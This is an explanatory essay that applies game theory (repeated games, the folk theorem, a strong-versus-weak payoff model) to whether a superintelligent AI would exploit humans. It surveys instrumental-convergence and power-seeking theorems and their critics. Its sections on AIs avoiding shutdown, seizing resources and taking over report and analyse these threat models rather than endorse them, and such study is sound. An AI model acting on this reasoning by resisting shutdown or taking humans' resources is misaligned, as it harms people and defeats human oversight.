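# Would a much stronger AI exploit a weaker agent? The power-asymmetry argument and its critics

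## The question and the game theory it needs

The power-asymmetry argument applies game theory to how a strong party treats a weak one. According to the argument, an agent with nothing to fear from retaliation does better by taking what it wants than by cooperating. If so, a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at practically everything, would cooperate with humans only if it cared about them.

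Unequal power is common without AI. Suppose a farmer has grown lettuce for a supermarket chain at an agreed price of 10,000 dollars, and on harvest day the chain's buyer offers him only 4,000. The lettuce will rot within the week, nobody else nearby wants it, and a lawsuit would cost more than the crop. The buyer is the *strong agent* and the farmer the *weak agent* because she can take what he has and he cannot stop her on his own. She *exploits* him if she takes from him, or imposes terms on him, when a cooperative alternative is available. Here, the alternative is to pay the agreed price. Whether she will exploit him depends on details not yet specified, such as whether she needs his lettuce next year and whether other farmers will hear about it.

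People ask the same question about AI because companies are trying to build systems whose advantage over humans could be much larger than the buyer's advantage over the farmer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the race among AI companies to build systems at least as capable as humans, though nobody knows how to reliably make such systems pursue the goals humans want. An AI is *misaligned* if its goals differ from those of the humans it deals with. They then sort AIs by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system. A moderate-power system could win or lose a conflict with humans. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity, and they remark that such systems "may simply not need anything from humans". They concentrate on moderate-power systems, where they think law can make a difference, whereas the power-asymmetry argument is about high-power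 ones.

The opposing hope is that humans and AI will need each other and both gain from cooperating, so the relationship will stay good for both. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) describes this hope in order to criticise it. Judging between the hope and the power-asymmetry argument requires a few concepts from game theory.

### Games, payoffs and what "rational" means

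In game theory, a *game* is a situation in which choosing well requires anticipating what others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry illustrates this by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. With the rock, you need to know about the rock and the slope, but with a person you also need to think about how they will respond, which depends on what they expect from you.

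A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is by a player's own standards. Two neighbouring farmers, equal in every respect, each have a harvest to bring in. Each can help the other or stay at home. In each cell of the table, the first number is the first farmer's payoff and the second is the neighbour's.

| | Neighbour helps | Neighbour stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **First farmer helps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
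| **First farmer stays home** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the neighbour helps, the first farmer gets 5 by staying home and 3 by helping. If the neighbour stays home, the first farmer gets 1 by staying home and 0 by helping. Staying home is better either way, which makes it a *dominant strategy*. The same is true for the neighbour, so both stay home and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had helped.

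A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The only equilibrium in this table is for both farmers to stay home. A farmer who switched to helping would see their payoff drop from 1 to 0. Both helping is not an equilibrium, because either farmer could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by staying home.

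Any game with this ordering of payoffs is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. The two moves are usually called "cooperate" and "defect". Salib and Goldstein use the same four numbers, multiplied by a thousand, for a game in which humans and AIs can either attack or ignore each other.

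A game can have an equilibrium even when no player has a dominant strategy. In the stag hunt, based on a story from Rousseau, two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each. A hunter who goes after a stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Each hunter's best move depends on what the other does, and there are two equilibria, both hunting stag and both hunting hare. Hunters who trust each other to hunt stag will reach the better one. Trust wouldn't get the two farmers to cooperate, because a farmer who is certain of the neighbour's help does best by staying at home.

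Game theorists call a player *rational* if it can rank outcomes, work out which actions lead to which outcomes, and pick the action that leads to the best one available. The definition doesn't restrict the player's goals. In the encyclopedia's example, one saint wants to feed the children of Calcutta and another the children of Bogotá. An aid agency will give the most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's city, and least if each names her own. Each saint serves her own city's children best by naming that city, whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma even though neither is selfish.

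The payoffs include any kindness the players feel. If each of the two farmers counted the neighbour's payoff as fully as their own, mutual help would be worth 6 to each, one-sided help 5, and mutual neglect 2. Helping would then be the dominant strategy, so there would be no dilemma. Some philosophers in the Kantian tradition object that truly rational players would choose mutual help even with the original numbers, because they would see that it is better for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the numbers already include everything the players care about, so the objection in effect replaces the players with different ones. That seems right here, because the question is what an agent with given goals will do, though it leaves open whether those goals are good.

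This thin notion of rationality also makes it possible to discuss the goals of machines without settling what machines are. Mohseni attributes preferences to AI systems based on what they reliably do and makes no claim about their inner states. On this reading, saying that an AI "wants" more computing power means that it reliably acts in ways that get it more.

### Reasoning backwards

When players move in turn, each can work out what to do by reasoning back from the last move. This is called *backward induction*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates it with a game in which five one-dollar bills lie on a table. Two players take turns picking up either one bill or two. The game ends when someone takes two or the bills run out, and both players keep what they have.

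Suppose two bills are left, it is the second player's turn, and she already has one dollar. Taking both bills leaves her with three dollars and taking one leaves her with two, so she takes both. One move earlier, with three bills left, the first player can foresee this. He ends with three dollars if he takes two bills and two dollars if he takes one, so he takes two. With four bills left, the second player compares two dollars with one and also takes two. The first player therefore takes two bills on his opening move, and the game ends with two dollars for him, none for her, and three on the table.

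Real people rarely play this way. The reasoning requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. A slight doubt anywhere in the chain can make it sensible to leave a bill and see what happens. Backward induction is best understood as showing what follows when there is no such doubt.

It is also the standard test of a threat. The lettuce farmer might threaten to plough the crop into the ground rather than sell it for 4,000 dollars. The buyer works backwards and sees that if she holds firm, he will have to choose between 4,000 dollars and nothing, and will take the 4,000. A *credible threat* is one that its maker would have reason to carry out, so the farmer's is not credible. The economist Thomas Schelling made credible threats central to the theory of conflict, and according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize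 in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005), Reinhard Selten later formalised his ideas. Selten required that the players' strategies be best replies to each other at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach, which rules out any equilibrium that rests on a bluff.

Schelling also saw that a player can gain by having fewer options. Suppose the farmer joins a cooperative that fines any member 10,000 dollars for accepting less than the agreed price. He would now lose 6,000 dollars by selling for 4,000, so he really would plough the lettuce under. If the chain can resell the crop for 15,000 dollars, the buyer will pay the full price, because a margin of 5,000 dollars is better than getting no lettuce.

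But this threat works only because she would miss the lettuce. If a nearby farm can supply the same crop on the same terms, she loses nothing when he ploughs his under, so the threat fails even if the cooperative has made it credible by binding him to it.

### Why equals can cooperate when they expect to meet again

The two neighbouring farmers have harvests every year, and a farmer who stays home this autumn may get no help the next. How much that matters depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which measures how much next round's payoff counts today. It ranges from 0 (not at all) to almost 1 (nearly as much as a payoff today). With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 100 next year counts as 90 now, and one in two years counts as 81. A payoff of 100 every year forever, starting now, is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000.

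A low δ can mean that the players are impatient or that their relationship may well end, and the mathematics is the same in both cases. If δ = 0.9 is the chance that the players will meet again after each round, they will meet ten times on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the chance of meeting again as one explanation for why customers tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones.

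Suppose each farmer follows a rule called Grim, which is to help every year until the neighbour once stays home, and then never help again. A farmer whose neighbour follows this rule can compare two streams of payoffs.

- Helping every year: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Staying home from now on: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

The first is at least as large as the second whenever δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, the farmer compares 30 with 14 and helps. At δ = 0.2, the farmer compares 3.75 with 5.25 and stays home. The choice changes because future payoffs count for more at the higher δ, not because the farmer is kinder.

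All of this depends on the farmers not knowing which round is the last. If both know that they will sell up after the tenth harvest, neither has a reason to help in the tenth year. Staying home in the ninth year then loses them no future help, so neither has a reason to help that year either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier year, back to the first. In experiments with a known last round, people do cooperate for a while, but they learn to defect earlier as they gain experience.

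*Tit-for-tat* is a gentler rule than Grim. A farmer following it helps in the first year and afterwards does whatever the neighbour did the year before. Because the neighbour can regain help by helping again, cooperation requires more patience than it does under Grim. Against tit-for-tat, a farmer could stay home every other year and collect alternating payoffs of 5 and 0, which beats a steady 3 unless δ is at least 2/3. Tit-for-tat became famous by winning a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, for which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had invited game theorists to submit programs. It then won a second tournament, whose sixty-three entrants had all seen the results of the first.

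Tit-for-tat's reputation has since fallen somewhat. In a close replication of Axelrod's tournament some twenty years later, it finished fourteenth out of fifty. It also does badly when players make mistakes, because one accidental defection sets off a long series of reprisals. With the payoffs above and any fixed rate of error below one half, the average payoff for two tit-for-tat players in a long game drifts towards 2.25 a round instead of 3. More forgiving rules do better when errors are rare.

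The general result behind these examples is the *folk theorem*, so called because nobody is sure who first recognised it. Informally, if players are patient enough and there is no known last round, a repeated game has a great many equilibria, with almost any amount of cooperation. The farmers could settle into helping every year, half the time, or never. The main limit is that no player will accept a lower average payoff than they could secure against an opponent set on punishing them, which is 1 for each farmer. So repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, Robert Aumann, who shared the 2005 economics prize with Schelling, showed that peaceful cooperation is often an equilibrium of a repeated game even when the parties' short-run interests conflict sharply.

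Punishment sustains cooperation in all these cases. Either farmer can cut the other's payoff from 3 to 1 by withdrawing help. The formal argument about unequal agents starts by assuming that one agent lacks this power.

### Ability, gain and motive

People debating powerful AI often conflate three questions: whether the strong agent *can* exploit the weak one, whether it *would gain* by doing so, and whether it *would want to*.

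Whether a stronger agent can exploit a weaker one depends on its means and the resistance it would face. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* treats a takeover attempt as a rational choice from the AI's own perspective, so a misaligned AI would attempt one only if it saw at least some realistic chance of success. But the ability to exploit someone isn't enough to tell us whether an agent will do it, just as we can't tell whether the supermarket buyer will cheat the farmer only from knowing that she could do so every autumn.

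The gain from exploiting a weaker party has to be measured against the gain from cooperating with it. A buyer who bankrupts the only lettuce farmer in the district gets one cheap crop and then no lettuce. Many of the more hopeful views about AI rest on this comparison. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni discusses, argues that there may still be well-paid work for most humans even if AI is better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. Salib and Goldstein likewise think that trade with humans could stay worthwhile for AIs long after AIs surpass them. Matthew Barnett, another writer in Mohseni's survey, makes the separate point that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them.

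The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton both think an AI's motives depend on its goals, but they reach different conclusions. LeCun expects AI systems to remain subservient however intelligent they become, because humans set their goals. Hinton thinks an AI will replace humans unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Neither view depends on the AI being weak or on humans having anything to sell.

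It is useful to separate gain from motive, even though a payoff in strict game theory already includes everything a player cares about. Here, gain is measured in the things the two parties compete for (money, land, energy, computing power), and motive depends on the agent's own goals. A buyer who is fond of the farmer stands to gain 6,000 dollars by cheating him but does not want to. We can calculate the gain from the prices, but we have to know something about the buyer to learn that he is fond of the farmer.

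## The basic model: a strong agent facing one that cannot hit back

The power-asymmetry argument is much older than game theory. In 416 BC, Athens sent thirty-eight ships to the neutral island of Melos and demanded that it become a tribute-paying ally. Thucydides presents the negotiations as a dialogue. The Athenians refuse to discuss whether their demand is just, because they think questions of justice arise only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". So the Melians appeal to Athens's interests. They warn that other neutral cities will become its enemies, that Sparta may send help, and that the larger force doesn't always win. The Athenians accept these risks, partly because they think their own subjects would see sparing Melos as a sign of weakness. The island surrendered after a siege, and the Athenians killed the men, enslaved the women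 and children, and settled five hundred colonists there.

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), started from the premise that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. Everyone therefore has reason to fear everyone else, and fear of death gives them a reason to make peace. Where there is no government, Hobbes thinks it reasonable for people to master others until no one is strong enough to endanger them. An agent that no one can endanger from the start lacks the fear that leads Hobbes's people to make peace.

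In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argued that the rules of justice, especially those about property, owe all their merit to being useful. To show this, he imagined situations in which they would be useless. If everything people wanted were available without effort, nobody would bother with property. After a shipwreck, nobody would call it a crime to grab whatever keeps you afloat. He then imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment".

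Hume concluded that we would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity, but that justice would place no restraint on us. We would not have to respect their property, since, he wrote, "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". *Hume on Resentment* (Baier, 1980) points out that such creatures could resent their position and still be powerless to change it. Hume's earlier *Treatise* had not mentioned equality of power as a condition of justice, and Baier thinks that relations between men and women led him to add it.

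Hume gave three real cases. He thought humans plainly stand in this relation to animals. Europeans in America were tempted to think they stood in it to the native people, and they abandoned both justice and humanity. In many countries men had reduced women to something like slavery, and men acting together were strong enough to keep them there, but Hume thought women could usually break up the men's alliance by persuasion and charm. The American case counts against relying on compassion, and Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that compassion in general protects the powerless too weakly.

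In the power-asymmetry argument, humans take the place of Hume's weaker creatures, and an AI takes the place Hume gave to humans. Hume could assume that the stronger side had some compassion because it was human, but an AI might have none.

### A single encounter

In the simplest version of the model, the strong agent makes one choice. It can cooperate with the weak agent and get c, or take what the weak agent has and get t, where t already allows for whatever the strong agent uses up in taking. If it takes, there is a probability q that the weak agent manages to retaliate, and retaliation costs the strong agent r. The expected payoff from taking is t − qr, so taking is rational when

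t − qr > c.

In other words, the strong agent takes when the extra gain, t − c, is larger than the expected loss, qr.

The supermarket buyer from earlier can resell the farmer's lettuce for 15,000 dollars. Paying the agreed 10,000 leaves her 5,000, which is c. Paying only 4,000 leaves her 11,000, which is t, so she gains 6,000 by cheating him. If losing a lawsuit would cost her 20,000 dollars and there is a 40 per cent chance that he sues and wins, her expected loss is 8,000 and she pays the agreed price. If the chance is 10 per cent, her expected loss is 2,000 and she cheats him. In the original story, a lawsuit would cost the farmer more than the crop is worth, so his threat to sue isn't credible and q is zero however large r is.

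Because q and r are multiplied, a small chance of a large loss can give a strong agent good reason to avoid a fight it is almost sure to win. With c = 3 and t = 5, the strong agent gains 2 by taking. A 20 per cent chance of losing 10 cancels that gain, and so does a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 2,000. The model's weak agent is one for which qr is negligible compared with t − c, which is a stronger condition than being likely to lose. The Melians twice captured parts of the Athenian siege lines and killed some of the soldiers, so their retaliation did Athens some harm, but not enough to save them.

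As qr falls to zero, the condition becomes t > c, and the strong agent takes whenever it gains more by taking than by cooperating. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), which applies this to AI, an all-powerful AI always steals in a one-off encounter because stealing saves it the price of what it wants. But t isn't always larger than c, even in a single encounter. For example, a concert promoter who robs the pianist gets a wallet but loses the concert, which may be worth more.

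### Repeated encounters

Now suppose the two agents meet repeatedly and qr is zero. The weak agent can't hurt the strong one, but it can stop cooperating. If the strong agent takes, it gets t in that round and v in every later round. Here v includes everything the strong agent can get without the weak agent's willing help, such as what it produces by itself and what it can keep taking by force.

The strong agent compares two streams of payoffs.

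- Cooperating every round: c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1 − δ)
- Taking now: t + δv + δ²v + … = t + δv/(1 − δ)

Cooperation holds only if the first is at least as large as the second:

c/(1 − δ) ≥ t + δv/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives c ≥ (1 − δ)t + δv. If t is larger than v, this rearranges to

δ ≥ (t − c)/(t − v).

In the table, v rises while c stays at 3 and t at 5. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 whatever the value of v.

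| v | Lowest δ at which cooperation holds | Value of taking at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 23 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 27.5 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 31.1 |
| 3 | none below 1 | 32 |
| 4 | none | 41 |

With v = 1, the strong agent is in the same position as one of the neighbouring farmers. With v = 3, it earns the same in later rounds whether it takes or cooperates. Taking earns 5 in the first round and cooperating earns 3, so taking is better at any level of patience δ below 1.

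Patience usually favours cooperation, but once v is above c it favours taking. With v = 4, taking beats cooperating by 11 at δ = 0.9 and by 101 at δ = 0.99, because a patient agent gives more weight to later rounds, in which it gets 4 instead of 3. Similarly, Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, finds that in a model where humans may shut an AI down, a more far-sighted AI gains more by removing that risk.

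If v is less than c, a patient strong agent has reason to cooperate even with a weak agent that could never hurt it. The short version of the power-asymmetry argument, which goes straight from "cannot retaliate" to "will be exploited", leaves out this condition. If the buyer could find no other lettuce after cheating the farmer, v is zero and she should pay him fairly as long as δ is at least 0.55. If a distant supplier would leave her a margin of 3,000 dollars a year, δ must be at least 0.75 for fair payment to be her better choice. If a nearby farm offers the same lettuce on the same terms, v equals c and she gains more by cheating him, however patient she is.

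Retaliation can be put back into the repeated model. If it comes once, in the round when the strong agent takes, cooperation holds only if

qr ≥ (t − c) + δ(v − c)/(1 − δ).

With v = 3, an expected loss of 2 is enough, as in the single encounter. With v = 4, the expected loss must be at least 11 at δ = 0.9 and 101 at δ = 0.99. So a threat big enough to protect the weak agent in a single encounter can be far too small against a patient strong agent that expects to do better without the weak one. With v = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is negative, so the weak agent needs no threat beyond withdrawing its cooperation.

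### Why the folk theorem does not help

The folk theorem's lower limit on payoffs matters more for cooperation here than it did for the farmers. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, define a player's reservation value as the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. No equilibrium of a single or repeated game gives a player less than this on average. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, call this requirement obvious.

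It matters because of how Fudenberg and Maskin prove the theorem for two players. If either player deviates from the agreed behaviour, each switches for a while to a strategy that holds the other's payoff as low as possible. This works between the neighbouring farmers because each can reduce the other's payoff from 3 to 1. The weak agent can withdraw everything it has to offer, but the strong agent still gets v. If v is 4 and cooperation is worth 3, the strong agent does better under punishment than by cooperating.

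The folk theorem applies to players who face the same game every round, whereas taking someone's land or factories can change the game permanently. The lower limit holds in either case, because an agent that can secure more than c whatever the weak agent does has no reason to settle for c.

The weak agent could still offer better terms. If v is 4, an arrangement worth 4.5 a round to the strong agent could hold, provided the strong agent is patient enough and cooperation produces enough to supply the 4.5. The weak agent would secure peace by giving up some of its own share. What it has left would depend on how much the two produce together, which the basic model doesn't specify.

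### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

In the basic model, only the strong agent is tempted to defect, and it is safe because the weak agent has no way of taking from it. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma like the neighbouring farmers', where both players are tempted and both have to worry about the other.

*Reputation and Repeated Games* (Rasmussen 2006) describes a less extreme version of this imbalance from economics, a "one-sided" prisoner's dilemma between a seller and a customer who can't judge quality before buying. The seller gets 5 for selling a good product, 10 for passing off a bad one as good, and 0 if the customer refuses to buy. The customer prefers an honest sale to anything else and refuses only to avoid getting a bad product. In the notation used here, c = 5, t = 10 and v = 0, so the seller can have reason to stay honest if δ is at least 0.5.

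Two more points from Rasmussen's discussion also apply to unequal agents. Selling bad products remains an equilibrium however patient the seller is, because customers who expect bad products won't buy, and a seller without customers gains nothing from making good ones. But customers can help keep a seller honest by paying well above the cost of production, which in effect raises c by giving the seller future profits to lose.

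All this depends on the customer being able to walk away and leave the seller with nothing. If v is above c, the game is closer to what Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls Deadlock, in which at least one player prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Oye was writing about states, which have no authority above them to enforce agreements. He says conflict is inevitable if both the Soviet Union and the United States prefer an arms race to arms control. He also cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to check whether the parties to a conflict had any common interest before asking why they failed to act on it.

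The difference affects which remedies could work. Two farmers in a prisoner's dilemma would both sign an enforceable contract, because each would get 3 instead of 1. A strong agent with c = 3 and v = 4 would lose by signing the same contract, so someone with enough power to make it comply would have to impose the contract.

### What the model assumes

The derivations are simple algebra, and their conclusions follow if the numbers are right. People disagree about whether the numbers describe a powerful AI and the humans it deals with. The table lists the assumptions behind the pessimistic case, the quantities they affect, and what would change if they were false.

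| Assumption | Quantity affected | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| There are only two parties. | q and r | Allies can help the weak agent retaliate, which raises qr. |
| Nobody else is watching. | v | Others may refuse to deal with an agent that they have seen exploit someone, which lowers v. |
| The strong agent knows for certain how powerful each side is. | q | It must allow for a defence that it has overlooked, which raises q. |
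| Conflict is cheap. | t | Fighting uses up resources or damages what the strong agent wants, which lowers t. |
| The strong agent has nothing further to gain from the weak one. | v compared with c | The weak agent keeps supplying something that the strong one can't replace, which can keep v below c. |
| The strong agent does not care about the weak one. | c, t and v | Caring raises c and lowers t and v. |
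| Only the causal effects of a choice count. | c compared with t | The strong agent may also consider what its choice implies about how similar agents behave, which can make cooperating worth more. |

Cooperation can become rational if just one assumption is false, but the assumption has to be far enough from true. In the earlier example, c = 3, t = 5, v = 4 and δ = 0.9. If others refuse to deal with an exploiter, v falls, but it has to fall below about 2.8 before cooperation is the better choice. A boycott that lowers v to 3.5 would reduce the strong agent's payoff in every later round and still leave it better off taking.

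Several of the assumptions also become more accurate as the gap in power widens. A more capable AI would be harder to surprise or hurt, so q would fall. It could win using fewer resources, which raises t, and do more of its own work, which raises v. An arrangement that holds while an AI depends on people could therefore break down later, even if the AI's goals and patience stay the same. In the model, an agent's concern for others does not depend on its power.

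## What the stronger agent wants: goals, promises and the cost of sparing the weak

The basic model assumes that the strong agent wants what the weak one has. A supermarket buyer with no use for lettuce, for example, has no reason to cheat a lettuce farmer. Nobody knows what a superintelligent AI would want. The usual reply is that this hardly matters, because whatever the AI wants, it will need energy, materials and machines to get it, and humans have some of each.

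Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still be dangerous. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to protect themselves, preserve their goals and gather resources unless their designers specifically prevented it. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In Bostrom's stock example, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would avoid being destroyed, because its destruction would mean fewer paperclips, and would gather resources to make more. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AIs that maximise reward, and concludes that they could come into conflict with humans over survival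 and resources even if their assigned goal had nothing to do with humans.

### Two formal versions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the universe as a set of regions. At each step, the AI chooses what to do in each region and how to divide its resources among the regions. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The AI gives the final state of each region a value, adds up the values, and follows the plan with the highest total.

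Suppose humans live in a region to which the AI is indifferent, meaning that it values every possible state of that region equally. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that replaces whatever resources it uses and yields extra, such as building solar panels that generate more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three things about cheap lunches in the human region.

1. If the AI can take one using only resources that its best plan leaves idle, it loses nothing by doing so.
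2. If the proceeds let the AI do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan includes drawing resources from the human region.
3. If the AI does care about the human region, this is still true as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

For example, suppose the AI can achieve 100 units of value outside the human region without the region's resources and 120 with them. If the AI values the region's best and worst states 5 units apart, using those resources leaves it at least 15 units better off. If the difference is 30, the theorem doesn't determine what the AI will do.

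Benson-Tilsen and Soares also work through a toy universe made of bits. The AI's goal is to set as many bits as possible to 1, and it can destroy a bit to get the energy to flip another. If it gives the human region no weight, it destroys practically every bit there, provided there are enough zeros elsewhere to flip. If it gives the region some weight, it still changes the region, setting many of the bits to 1 and destroying the rest.

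They use the model to answer the objection, discussed in Yudkowsky's 2024 essay on sunlight, that space has far more energy than Earth. An AI that can build solar panels in the asteroid belt can also build them on Earth. Anyone who claims it would leave Earth alone has to show that it would lose more than it gained by stripping the planet. They find this implausible, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day.

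But an AI can draw resources from a region by trading with it as well as by robbing it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this, and conclude that their AI would trade with humans only while trade brought in more than force. The theorems therefore give the strong agent a reason to want what humans have, but it must still compare cooperating with taking, as in the basic model.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask what an agent would do if we knew only that it acted optimally for some goal. Suppose a robot can end up permanently in one of three states: in the kitchen, in the garden or shut down. Give these states rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. A patient robot heads for the state with the highest reward. That state is shutdown in two of the six possible orders, so the robot avoids shutdown in the other four. With a thousand possible end states,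 it avoids shutdown in 999 out of every 1,000 orders.

The general theorem compares two branches of a decision, where the larger branch contains a copy of everything the smaller one offers. Whatever rewards we start with, at least as many ways of reshuffling them favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. The proof works by pairing: for every assignment of rewards that favours the smaller branch, swapping the rewards of matching states gives one that favours the larger. Turner and colleagues measure the power an agent has in a state s by how well it could do from there, averaged over many goals:

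power(s) = (1 − δ)/δ × average of (best achievable value from s − reward at s).

The subtraction leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps power finite as δ approaches 1. If rewards are independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

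These results apply to optimal agents in small, fully known worlds. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), later work extended them to some suboptimal agents and to agents that learn their goals. The step from seeking power to harming others is only a conjecture. Turner and colleagues expect very patient agents to gather resources at the expense of everyone else, but write that they don't yet formally understand when or why this would happen.

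### What has to be added

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that these theorems prove much less than people need them to. Money would help him with many of his goals, he points out, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Showing that power is useful for many goals does not show that many agents will seek it, let alone that they will seek so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. He thinks the theorems support at most the weaker claims.

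To challenge Turner and colleagues, he imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that is a good prediction, adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make AIs harmless. But if the prediction fails because an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states was a poor way to predict its behaviour. Similarly, Thorstad (2026) says in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a decent person who could help an old lady cross the street doesn't become more likely to harm her just because there are many ways to harm her.

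This seems right as a criticism of counting, because an AI gets its goals from training, which is nothing like shuffling rewards at random. But the criticism doesn't help with an AI whose goal we already know to be dangerous. A paperclip maximiser would stay out of Dreamland because it couldn't make paperclips there.

Thorstad replies to Benson-Tilsen and Soares that designers could simply give the region where humans live a large weight in the AI's goals. That would be easy if designers wrote those goals by hand, but modern systems learn their goals, sometimes wrongly. Thorstad accepts this but doubts that the errors will be large enough to cause a catastrophe. In support, he reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal shows that the model can recognise a terrible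 plan, but it is weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do when acting on its own. Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation.

He also grants the conditional claim at the centre of the power-asymmetry argument. He calls it plausible, though hardly new, that AIs with no concern for humanity would treat it badly, and compares this to his own indifference to the coffee beans he grinds every morning. So his critique is mainly about whether AIs will lack concern for us. To get from "resources are useful" to "it takes ours", we would have to add that:

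- the AI still has a use for more resources after taking what it can get elsewhere;
- it values the extra resources more than it values humans or rules against taking from them;
- the resources are worth the effort and risk of taking them;
- taking them yields more than trading for them.

Greater power makes the last two conditions easier to meet. The first two depend on the AI's goals, and no theorem about agents in general can establish them.

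Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the convergence thesis but thinks its predictions are limited. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the others will choose the first option. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second, because a chance of 1/4 is better than 1/9. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would let us predict the agent's choice without knowing its goals.

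However, whatever an agent's goals, no position is better than being able to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be most predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, unless the agent already expects to do very well without that power or would have to give up a lot to get it. The power-asymmetry argument is about this kind of agent. He leaves open when gaining power requires taking it from others.

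### What it costs to leave humans alone

An AI that controlled nearly everything could leave humans alive by giving up a tiny share of its resources. Suppose that share is one part in a million. How much this would set back the AI's goal depends on whether it is an *insatiable goal*, one that more resources would always advance, however many the AI already had. In the table, 1 is the most value the AI could get from its goal.

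| The AI's goal | Value lost by leaving humans one part in a million |
|---|---|
| Insatiable, with every unit of resources equally useful | 0.000001 |
| Insatiable, but levelling off, so that a thousandth of the resources achieves half the maximum value | about 0.000000001 |
| Satiable, and fully achieved with a tenth of the resources | 0 |

An AI in the top row that gives humans no weight prefers 1 to 0.999999, so it takes the last millionth. A maximiser has no reason to ignore so small a difference, though we might. In the basic model, v is slightly larger than c, so patience won't make the AI cooperate.

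Even a slight concern for humans or a small risk of retaliation can change this decision. Suppose taking and keeping everything yields 1 a year and sparing humans yields 0.999999. The AI will leave humans alone if it values their survival at more than 0.000001 on the same scale. In the basic model, it will also spare them if its expected one-off loss from retaliation is at least 0.000001/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, that is a hundred-thousandth of a year's output. But at δ = 0.999999 it is a full year's output, because a very patient AI counts the small annual gain over a very long time.

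The satiable AI gains nothing from the last millionth, so even a slight drawback to taking it would be a reason not to. But a goal can look satiable without being so. An AI that wants exactly one million paperclips might use any spare resources to guard or recount them. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that one insatiable preference is enough to make a whole set of preferences insatiable. A person's need for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but someone who also wants to keep improving the world will always have a use for more resources.

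*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence arguments assume an agent with a single overriding goal, whereas truly intelligent agents have to balance many values. Those values may not include human welfare. If they do, and the agent adds its preferences together, even a slight concern for humans can be enough for it to give up a millionth of the paperclips it could make.

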